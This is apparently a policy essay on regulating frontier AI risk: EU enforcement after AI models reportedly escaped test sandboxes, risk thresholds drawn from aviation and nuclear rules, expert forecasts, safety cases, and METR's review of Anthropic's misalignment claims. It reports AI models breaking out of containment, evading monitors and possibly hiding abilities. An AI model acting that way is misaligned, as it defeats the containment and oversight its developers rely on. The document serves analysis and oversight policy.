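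*彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) describes a disagreement over how the Act applies to testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed European Commission official agrees that the Commission would not enforce it during testing, but argues that it can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this view, the July attack qualifies because Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

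Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter suggested another route, treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument seems weak if the model was never on the market. It would be more plausible if the model was already on sale, or if the company's risk assessment for its released models should have covered its testing.

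The official's interpretation would let the Commission act if an escaped model reached a European company, but not against the weak sandbox that made the escape possible. Under product law, the sandbox itself would count as a defect, like a cracked handle on a kettle. European legislators could fix this by applying the duties on security and incident reporting from the start of training, while exempting ordinary research.

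The Commission has asked both companies how many incidents they had and how many affected the EU. Both have replied, but the Commission's spokesperson declined to publish the numbers.

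## Estimating and weighing catastrophic harm that has never occurred

People can estimate the chances of a catastrophe even if it has never happened and there are no past cases to count. Before a new airliner carries its first passenger, engineers estimate how likely it is to crash by combining the failure rates of its pumps, valves and wiring, which are known from past records of those parts.

If a step has no record either, an analyst can ask experts to estimate its probability. An expert who gives a disaster a 1 percent chance considers it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of 100. A single event can't show whether that estimate was right, but the expert's record on many other questions can show whether events they call 1 percent likely happen about 1 percent of the time.

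### Numerical targets for aircraft and reactors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, demands lower probabilities for worse failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these approximate limits for the systems of large aeroplanes:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest average chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
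| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: a few people seriously injured or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit goes back to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. A regulator of frontier AI could divide a risk limit among possible failures in the same way, but would have no accident rate from which to derive that limit.

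In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals for reactors by comparing them with the other dangers people face, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. For someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. If 1 in 2,000 people die in accidents each year, the plant may add an annual risk of at most 1 in 2 million. The NRC set a similar 0.1 percent goal for cancer deaths within ten miles. It also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. For damage to the reactor core, NRC staff used one event in 10,000 reactor-years (NRC, 1997).

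Legislators could set the same kind of goal for AI. If frontier models were allowed to add at most 1 in 2 million to each American's yearly risk of death, the limit for 340 million people would be 170 expected deaths a year. One disaster killing 1.7 million people every 10,000 years would reach that limit by itself. Showing that a model meets such a limit is much harder than choosing one.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The same problem applies to AI, since most of the feared catastrophes involve someone who intends harm. The commissioners also decided that the goals would not serve as limits, and an NRC paper concluded that risk estimates were still too uncertain to use numerical objectives as licensing requirements.

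In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed counting large accidents more heavily by applying a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 to early deaths. Raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 would make one accident that killed 1,000 people count as about 4,000 deaths. The final policy did not include this. Supporters of strict AI rules sometimes argue for a similar weighting, which would mean spending more to prevent one disaster than to prevent the same number of deaths in separate accidents.

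### Multiplying failure rates

To check a design against a target, engineers draw a fault tree. They start with the accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If two parts must both fail, they multiply the probabilities. If either failure would be enough, they add them, which is almost exact when the probabilities are small. One of the FAA examples goes like this:

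1. A working part fails once every 10 million hours. On a flight of two and a half hours, the chance is 1 in 4 million.
2. A second part can fail without anyone noticing. It fails four times every million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed can reach 4 in 1,000.
3. The chance of both failures on one flight is 1 in 4 million times 4 in 1,000, or 1 in a billion.
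4. Six other combinations of failures would cause the same accident. All seven together come to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or 0.9 in a billion per flight hour.

This total is just within the limit, but the design still fails. FAA rules also cap the chance of a hidden failure like the one in step 2 at 1 in 1,000, so that the aircraft doesn't depend too heavily on one remaining part. They also prohibit designs in which a single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe.

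The method needs failure rates for each part, ideally from years of service in similar aircraft. Even then, the FAA warns that the data are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. It doesn't think flight crew errors can be usefully quantified. For some emergency evacuation equipment, the agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability estimate, because so many factors affect an evacuation. The guidance also lists conditions for which there are no accepted data, such as air colder than −70 °C. A manufacturer must assume such a condition will occur unless it can justify a lower probability. Fault trees can also be badly wrong, as the precursor study suggested the 1975 reactor estimate was.

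A fault tree for an AI catastrophe might include a filter that fails to block a request, a monitor that misses the activity, and outside defenders who respond too late. Pre-release tests give rough failure rates for some filters and monitors, but multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent. A filter and a monitor that each miss 1 attack in 100 will together miss 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently, but 1 in 100 if they always miss the same attacks. After the Mythos 5 incident, the 1 in 10,000 figure would be hard to defend. A regulator could borrow the FAA's rule for missing data and assume that a safeguard will fail until the developer produces evidence that it works.

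### An expected-harm threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to build a risk estimate of this kind for frontier models. They wanted a common minimum standard, because developers' capability thresholds differ too much for outsiders to compare. Their method for cyberattacks has six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** They use ten kinds of attack, from simple password theft to the compromise of national infrastructure.
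2. **Estimate the harm without AI.** For each kind of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the success rate and the average loss. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, 50,000 attempts × 50 percent × $4 million gives $100 billion. The ten totals add up to $500 billion a year, an outside estimate of global cybercrime damage with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.
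3. **Estimate what AI would change.** They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10 percent more attacks on large companies, or 5,000 a year.
4. **Use a benchmark to estimate success.** Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on AISI's easier simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, so they assume that 60 percent of the extra attacks would succeed.
5. **Calculate the expected harm.** 5,000 × 60 percent × $4 million is $12 billion a year. With the other nine kinds of attack, the total added harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers.
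6. **Compare it with a limit.** They use $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. To stay below it, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows.

The result depends heavily on who can use the model:

| Access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
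| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

These figures are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues call most of their inputs "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting guesses. They chose the harm from each of the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion, and they cite no evidence for the effect of each type of access. They also estimated the success rate of a full network attack by multiplying the chances of success in its separate phases, which gave 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the benchmark figure. Using this lower rate would reduce the added harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

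A more basic problem is that the benchmark hardly affects the outcome. The researchers calculate that a model that failed all ten attempts on the simulated network would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, because most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other common attacks. A $1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access to a much weaker model too. SB 53's figure also applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small losses, so exceeding $1 billion in this calculation is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The estimate also ignores AI's help to defenders, although the researchers show that offsetting 75 percent of the harm from the most common attacks would still leave $30.7 billion.

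They actually propose a simpler minimum standard, which would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole simulated attack, with the computing budget and number of trials fixed in advance. They say this would be justified even if the dollar figures changed. A regulator could probably defend this standard more easily than the expected-harm limit, because a court that demanded precise data on formaldehyde would not accept the $67.9 billion estimate.

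The method gave no limit for biological weapons. The number of sophisticated attacks is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate, and the death toll is hypothetical. An attacker also has to get through several stages, such as planning, obtaining materials and spreading the agent, so help with one stage may not matter much if another remains nearly impossible. But some stages can be completed in more than one way. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 27 percent. Anterola and colleagues think experts could estimate the missing numbers, but that nobody could check their estimates against attacks that have never happened.

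The threshold for AI that automates AI research is based on the speed of progress instead of an estimate of harm. It is set at five times the earlier trend, sustained for at least three months. Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times. Speed is easier to measure than harm, but someone still has to explain why five times the trend is dangerous when four times is not.

### Marginal risk and acceptable risk

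A regulator has to decide which risk to count before comparing an estimate with a limit. Many developers use marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that these developers choose very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

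Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large increase in risk. If each model raises the risk by 10 percent, every increase looks minor, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. Ziosi and colleagues report that critics compare this to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. A fixed baseline avoids the problem. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021.

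Developers have a reasonable argument for comparing their models with competitors' models. If ten other models already answer a dangerous question, a filter on the eleventh prevents very little harm. But a government that can require filters on all eleven should compare the current risk with the risk if none of them answered. The right baseline therefore depends on who is making the decision and how many models the decision covers.

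There is also no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Aviation regulators also set limits, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own and express them as capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds show harm is possible without giving its likelihood or severity, and that companies often leave out a safety margin.

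There is no accepted way to add different risks together. A model could meet five separate limits of 1 in 10,000 a year and still have a total risk of nearly 1 in 2,000 a year. Combining risks is even harder when the harms are as different as deaths, stolen money and lost privacy.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended a compromise in which estimates of harm are used to set capability thresholds, and only the thresholds are used to make decisions about particular models. This seems sensible because officials can revise a poor estimate every year without having to defend it at every release, although a threshold based on a poor estimate will also be poor.

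### What expert forecasts can add

Surveys are the most direct source of probabilities for events with no record. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was 5 percent when they asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 10 percent when they asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, and the higher median apparently came from the wording of the question.

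Experts also disagree with good forecasters from other fields. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which both groups estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 12 percent among AI experts and about 2 percent among superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, these are roughly 1 in 600 and 1 in 3,600 a year. The participants spent months exchanging arguments, but the two groups' estimates remained far apart.

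Nobody can check those forecasts before 2100, but some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave them 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. However, the institute found that accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to how worried people were about extinction, so these results don't show whose long-term estimate is better.

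More specific forecasts are easier to use. In another of the institute's studies, published in 2025, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell back to 0.4 percent if screening of DNA orders were also compulsory and models had stronger safeguards. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but a model had already done so before the study came out. The estimated increase in risk is much harder to check than this forecast of AI's abilities.

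The people closest to a technology can also have reasons to prefer a low estimate of its risk. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which discouraged the agency from making more such estimates until the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that managers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost shuttles on 2 of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. An AI regulator would do well to ask a developer's engineers and executives for separate estimates.

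### The break-even probability

Break-even analysis rearranges the balancing test to find the lowest probability that would justify a rule. Let *p* be the yearly chance of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the fraction of the risk that the rule removes, and *C* the rule's yearly cost. The rule passes the test if:

**p × L × r ≥ C**

Dividing both sides by *L* × *r* gives the break-even probability:

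**p = C ÷ (L × r)**

For a rule that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk:

| Loss from one disaster | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 percent |
| $10 billion | 2 percent |
| $100 billion | 0.2 percent |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 percent |

This makes rough forecasts more useful. At the Consumer Product Safety Commission's $13 million per life, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a loss of $1.3 trillion. A $100 million rule that halved the risk would break even if the yearly chance of such an epidemic were about 0.015 percent. The experts' lower figure of 0.3 percent is about 20 times that, so the rule would be worthwhile even if they had overestimated the danger tenfold. A $5 billion rule would break even at about 0.77 percent. It would be worthwhile at 1.5 percent but not at 0.3 percent, so officials would need to know whether AI had raised the risk.

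Break-even analysis can also count against a rule. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated that the increase in US homeland security spending since 2001 would be worth its cost only if it prevented more than four attacks a day like the attempted Times Square bombing of 2010, each of which would otherwise have succeeded. Even without a precise forecast, one can doubt that the spending prevents that many attacks.

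The calculation still depends on *r*, which often gets less scrutiny than the probability. If the $100 million rule removed 1 percent of the risk instead of half, the break-even chance for a $1 trillion disaster would rise from 0.02 percent to 1 percent. A weak safeguard could therefore look worthwhile if the debate covered only the likelihood of the disaster. Ziosi and colleagues also say that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to very uncertain dangers and to harms that are hard to quantify. Break-even analysis helps with the uncertainty, but it still requires putting a value on the loss.

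### When the tail decides the answer

The size of the worst loss is often as uncertain as its probability. Suppose that in one case each tenfold larger loss is a hundred times less likely, and in another it is only ten times less likely:

| Loss | Chance in the first case | Expected loss | Chance in the second case | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | $10 million | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
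| $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in a million | $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 million | $10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |

In the first case the total is about $11 million, and larger disasters add almost nothing. In the second, each new row adds $10 million, so an analyst gets $40 million by stopping at $1 trillion and $70 million by continuing to $1 quadrillion. Statisticians call the second pattern a fat tail.

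The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that fat tails, or relatively high probabilities of extreme outcomes, can overwhelm cost-benefit analysis. With little data, scientists are unsure both which outcome is most likely and how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Because they may have underestimated the spread, they should treat extreme outcomes as more probable. A dollar also matters more to people who have lost nearly everything, so the dollar cost of a disaster that almost ruins society understates the harm. Under certain assumptions, these effects make the expected loss of welfare infinite, which would imply that society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk slightly.

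Weitzman didn't think society should do that. He thought the result showed that analysts should stop presenting a single confident number and examine the extreme outcomes as carefully as the likely ones. He was writing about the climate, but he also mentioned runaway computer systems as a possible catastrophe of this kind.

His fellow economist William Nordhaus replied that the infinite result holds only under special assumptions, including that losses have no upper limit. If every life on Earth is worth $13 million, the limit is about $100 quadrillion. With that limit, the expected loss in the second case would be a large but manageable $90 million. If each tenfold larger loss were only five times less likely, however, the expected loss would be about $5.1 billion. Nobody has the data to say which pattern fits AI, so a cost-benefit analysis of the largest disasters may mostly reflect what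 its author assumed about the tail.

### Invented probabilities

Very large losses also make it easy to justify almost any rule. With a possible loss of $100 quadrillion, a $100 million rule that halves the risk breaks even at a yearly chance of 1 in 500 million. No test or survey can distinguish that chance from zero. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) describes a similar problem, in which an unarmed stranger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. If Pascal multiplies the reward by his tiny chance of receiving it, a big enough promise will always persuade him.

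A rule might also raise the chance of disaster by 1 in 500 million, for example by driving AI research to a less careful country. If nobody has evidence that the rule would raise or lower the risk, nobody can calculate whether it helps. This is a strong objection to estimates made without evidence, and it supports the courts' demand for proof that a hazard is real. The objection is much weaker when there are demonstrated abilities, near misses and a plausible sequence of events leading to the harm. An expert forecast of 1 in 300 may still be wrong, but it can draw on that evidence.

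### Precaution and its costs

Some people would rather not multiply probability by harm when the probability estimates are so poor. The precautionary principle, in its strongest form, forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. For example, forbidding a new medicine protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats.

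Sunstein accepts a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes. Where people can estimate the probabilities, he thinks governments should take even unlikely disasters seriously and may reasonably pay something extra to avoid them, as people do when they buy insurance. Where nobody can assign probabilities, it can make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case, a rule called maximin. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he defends maximin for some grave dangers if the cost of avoiding them is not extreme. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had already argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which is close to what judges required of the matchbook standard.

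Maximin is too strict if experts can say anything useful about likelihood, because it treats a disaster with a 1 in 10 chance exactly like one with a 1 in 10 million chance. The case for it is stronger when precautions are cheap. The aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is precautionary in the same way, because it applies even to extremely unlikely failures. A similar rule for AI might require at least two separate defences between a dangerous model and the public. Officials could check for these defences without knowing the yearly chance of a disaster, but they would also have to confirm that no single mistake could defeat them all.

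Expensive precautions can cause deaths. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) that closing reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because the coal plants that replaced them polluted the air. Similarly, the NRC advisers thought in 1980 that if the country spent beyond some limit on reducing technological risks, the resulting economic instability would create greater ones.

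Suppose delaying a new AI model by one year would lead to 1,000 deaths that its medical uses would have prevented. If the feared disaster would kill a million people, the delay would save more lives than it loses, on average, only if it lowered the chance of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Developers who make this argument should have to support their estimate of 1,000 deaths as carefully as the regulator supports its estimate of the reduction in risk, because neither the model's benefits nor the disaster has been observed.

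## Safety cases, premarket approval and independent audits

A law can put the burden of proof on the maker instead of the regulator. A company can keep selling a product if the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can't establish that it is dangerous. The same lack of evidence would keep the product off the market if the company first had to show that it was safe. The company would then have a reason to investigate the danger, although moving the burden doesn't itself produce any evidence.

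### Toys and new drugs

US law already requires very different amounts of proof for different products:

| Product | What the maker needs before sale | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Usually nothing, unless a CPSC rule applies | The maker |
| Toy | Passing results under every CPSC children's rule that applies | A laboratory the CPSC has accepted |
| New drug | Trials showing that it is safe and works | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

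A toy maker sends samples to an accredited laboratory, which might check that no component a child can touch contains more than 100 parts per million of lead. The maker has to test again at regular intervals, and whenever it changes the design or materials in a way that could affect the result. It can even own the laboratory if the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is satisfied that the maker's managers can't influence the results.

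A testing laboratory can only check a product against existing rules. Fisher-Price sold about 4.7 million Rock 'n Play sleepers, which held babies at an incline, and recalled them in 2019 after more than 30 infants had died in them. No mandatory standard covered inclined sleepers, so the company could meet every legal testing requirement without showing that babies could breathe safely at that angle. Similarly, a laboratory could test a frontier model's hacking ability, but no rule defines what score would make the model safe to sell.

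Drug companies have to produce much more evidence. In 1960 Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, could hold the drug back without proving that it was dangerous. She kept finding the safety evidence incomplete, and each time Merrell had to start the 60 days again. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

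In 1962 Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it, and required them to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug worked. CPSC rules have to meet a standard with the same name, but the CPSC itself has to supply the evidence.

A company usually tests a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on several hundred patients, and then often on one to three thousand. The trials produce a small record of injuries among people who agreed to take the risk. If 3,000 patients take the drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Rarer reactions may appear only after approval, so the FDA keeps collecting reports and can withdraw its approval.

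An AI developer could similarly release a model to a few vetted customers first, which would reveal common failures. But a small trial can't measure a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The FDA also approves each drug for a stated use, and can accept serious side effects in a cancer treatment that it would reject in a headache pill. People use the same frontier model to write poems and to run computer networks, so an approval authority would have to decide which uses to approve.

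### Driverless cars without a crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, opened its fully driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard covered the software that drove the cars.

Waymo could not have proved from its crash record that its cars were as safe as human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the three-divided-by-*n* rule again. By the launch, Waymo had reported about 65,000 miles on public roads with nobody behind the wheel, less than a four-thousandth of the 275 million needed.

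The company therefore relied on several kinds of evidence. Francesca Favaro and colleagues at Waymo published its approach in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). The phrase comes from an international standard for car electronics, and the paper gives twelve criteria for judging a new version of the software. They include:

- an analysis of the system's hazards and its security against hackers;
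- how well the software avoids collisions in staged and simulated conflicts;
- how many collisions Waymo predicts, and how severe they would be;
- how the car behaves around pedestrians and cyclists;
- whether it obeys traffic rules and avoids blocking the road.

In its collision tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the road. In 2022 it reported that in reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the modeled driver would have avoided 62.5 percent of the collisions and Waymo's software 75 percent. With this comparison, Waymo can set a passing standard for its software without waiting for deaths, but the simulation has to be realistic.

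The evidence so far seems to support Waymo's argument. In 2025, company researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. That distance was too short to establish the death rate.

In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

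Frontier AI developers could copy the gradual release and the use of several criteria, but the human comparison is harder to copy. A driverless car has minor collisions long before it has killed many people, and everyone knows roughly what a careful driver does. No similar benchmark exists for how often an AI agent may try to evade its developer's control.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, the claim might be that a kettle won't tip over when a toddler pulls its cord, and the evidence might be a test in which the kettle stayed upright. To judge whether the test supports the claim, a reader also needs the argument, which explains why the force used was at least as strong as a toddler's pull.

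Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that governments encourage AI companies to produce safety cases, and consider using them to assess compliance with future regulation.

Suppose a developer wants to test a new model's hacking ability, and claims that the model will not break into anyone else's computers during the test. It argues that a break-in could happen only if three separate protections all failed:

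| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model won't try to leave the test environment | No attempts in 2,000 earlier runs | The model may try once it meets harder tasks |
| The environment will hold it if it tries | A security firm spent two weeks trying to break out and failed | The model may be a better hacker than the firm |
| Staff will stop it if it gets out | A monitor caught 98 of 100 staged escapes | Staff staged only the kinds of escape they knew about |

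Even after the 2,000 clean runs, the true rate of attempts could be as high as 1 in 670. At that rate, a test with 1,200 agents would probably include at least one attempt.

The weakest step is the claim about the test environment. The developer is running the test because it doesn't know how well the model can hack, so it can't be sure that the security firm's staff would find every flaw the model could find. This evidence becomes less convincing as models improve. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw that nobody at the company had known about.

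The developer could strengthen the argument more by copying the necessary software onto the test machines and disconnecting them from every outside network than by hiring a better security firm. With the machines disconnected, the claim would depend much less on who was the better hacker. A regulator could require these steps without a risk estimate.

### Safety cases during training

OpenAI published guidelines on 28 September 2026 for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become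 complex in new ways as their abilities grow.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines cover how the company trains models, contains them and monitors them. They also set rules for the people in charge:

1. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
2. Senior leaders review the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run.
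3. If staff do not acknowledge a priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically.
4. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissenting report is a good idea, since people who have spent months on a model will think of reasons to continue more easily than reasons to stop. But the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI, and the guidelines let them decide how strong an argument has to be.

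Safety engineers have criticised most earlier work on AI safety cases for starting too late. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that these cases mostly defend a finished model by reporting that testers found nothing wrong. Aviation engineers also run tests, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of careful decisions throughout its design. Developers of a frontier model could likewise record why they chose a training method, which hazards they expected from it and what they changed in response.

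Feakins and colleagues also object to some of the arguments. One published example cites evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports it. They also oppose turning a safety case into a fixed set of rules, because the point is to make the developer think about its own system. This is a problem for regulators, who need rules clear enough to enforce. A legislature could require every developer to submit a safety case that answers specified questions, but let the developer choose the argument.

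A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that people write to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote it missed the fire hazard, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. They also left many of the other hazards they listed unresolved.

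Ryan Greenblatt has made a related objection to AI safety cases. He says that writing a case encourages bad reasoning, so developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is built from evidence collected throughout development. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet their criticism by moving the argument into training, but the company would still write the case under pressure to continue the training run.

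### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case. In one section, Anthropic argued that misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic based this argument on eight main claims, including that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that other safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm. The risk rating had risen from "very low" in the previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document.

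The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

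They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model would pass the company's tests 90 percent of the time and a misaligned one 70 percent of the time. A pass would then lower the chance of misalignment only to about 8 percent. If misaligned models passed just 5 percent of the time, it would lower the chance to 0.6 percent. A regulator therefore needs to know how often the tests would miss a misaligned model, as well as whether this model passed.

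METR's conclusion about the overall risk may not hold for long, because it depends on the models' limited ability and the company keeps making them more capable. If METR is right, a standard based on this report would require the developer to produce stronger evidence on safeguards and alignment before the next large increase in ability.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without checking the underlying data. But they saw some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

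Outside reviewers can get a company to correct a weak argument. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from October, six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic also gave up its veto over the publication of their risk analysis, but kept the right to redact non-public information.

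METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the July models posed a low risk but said they might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

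Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger. But outsiders then have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking it. A government regulator could read the full evidence in confidence, as the FDA does with drug companies' trade secrets. Redaction also isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, reported that apart from some noted exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing important to the conclusions.

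### What auditors can verify

An auditor can check whether a company is doing what it says. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors test companies' safety claims and compare their practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. With enough access, an auditor could confirm that a filter is running on the version customers use, find out who can copy the model's weights, or interview staff about an alert that nobody answered.

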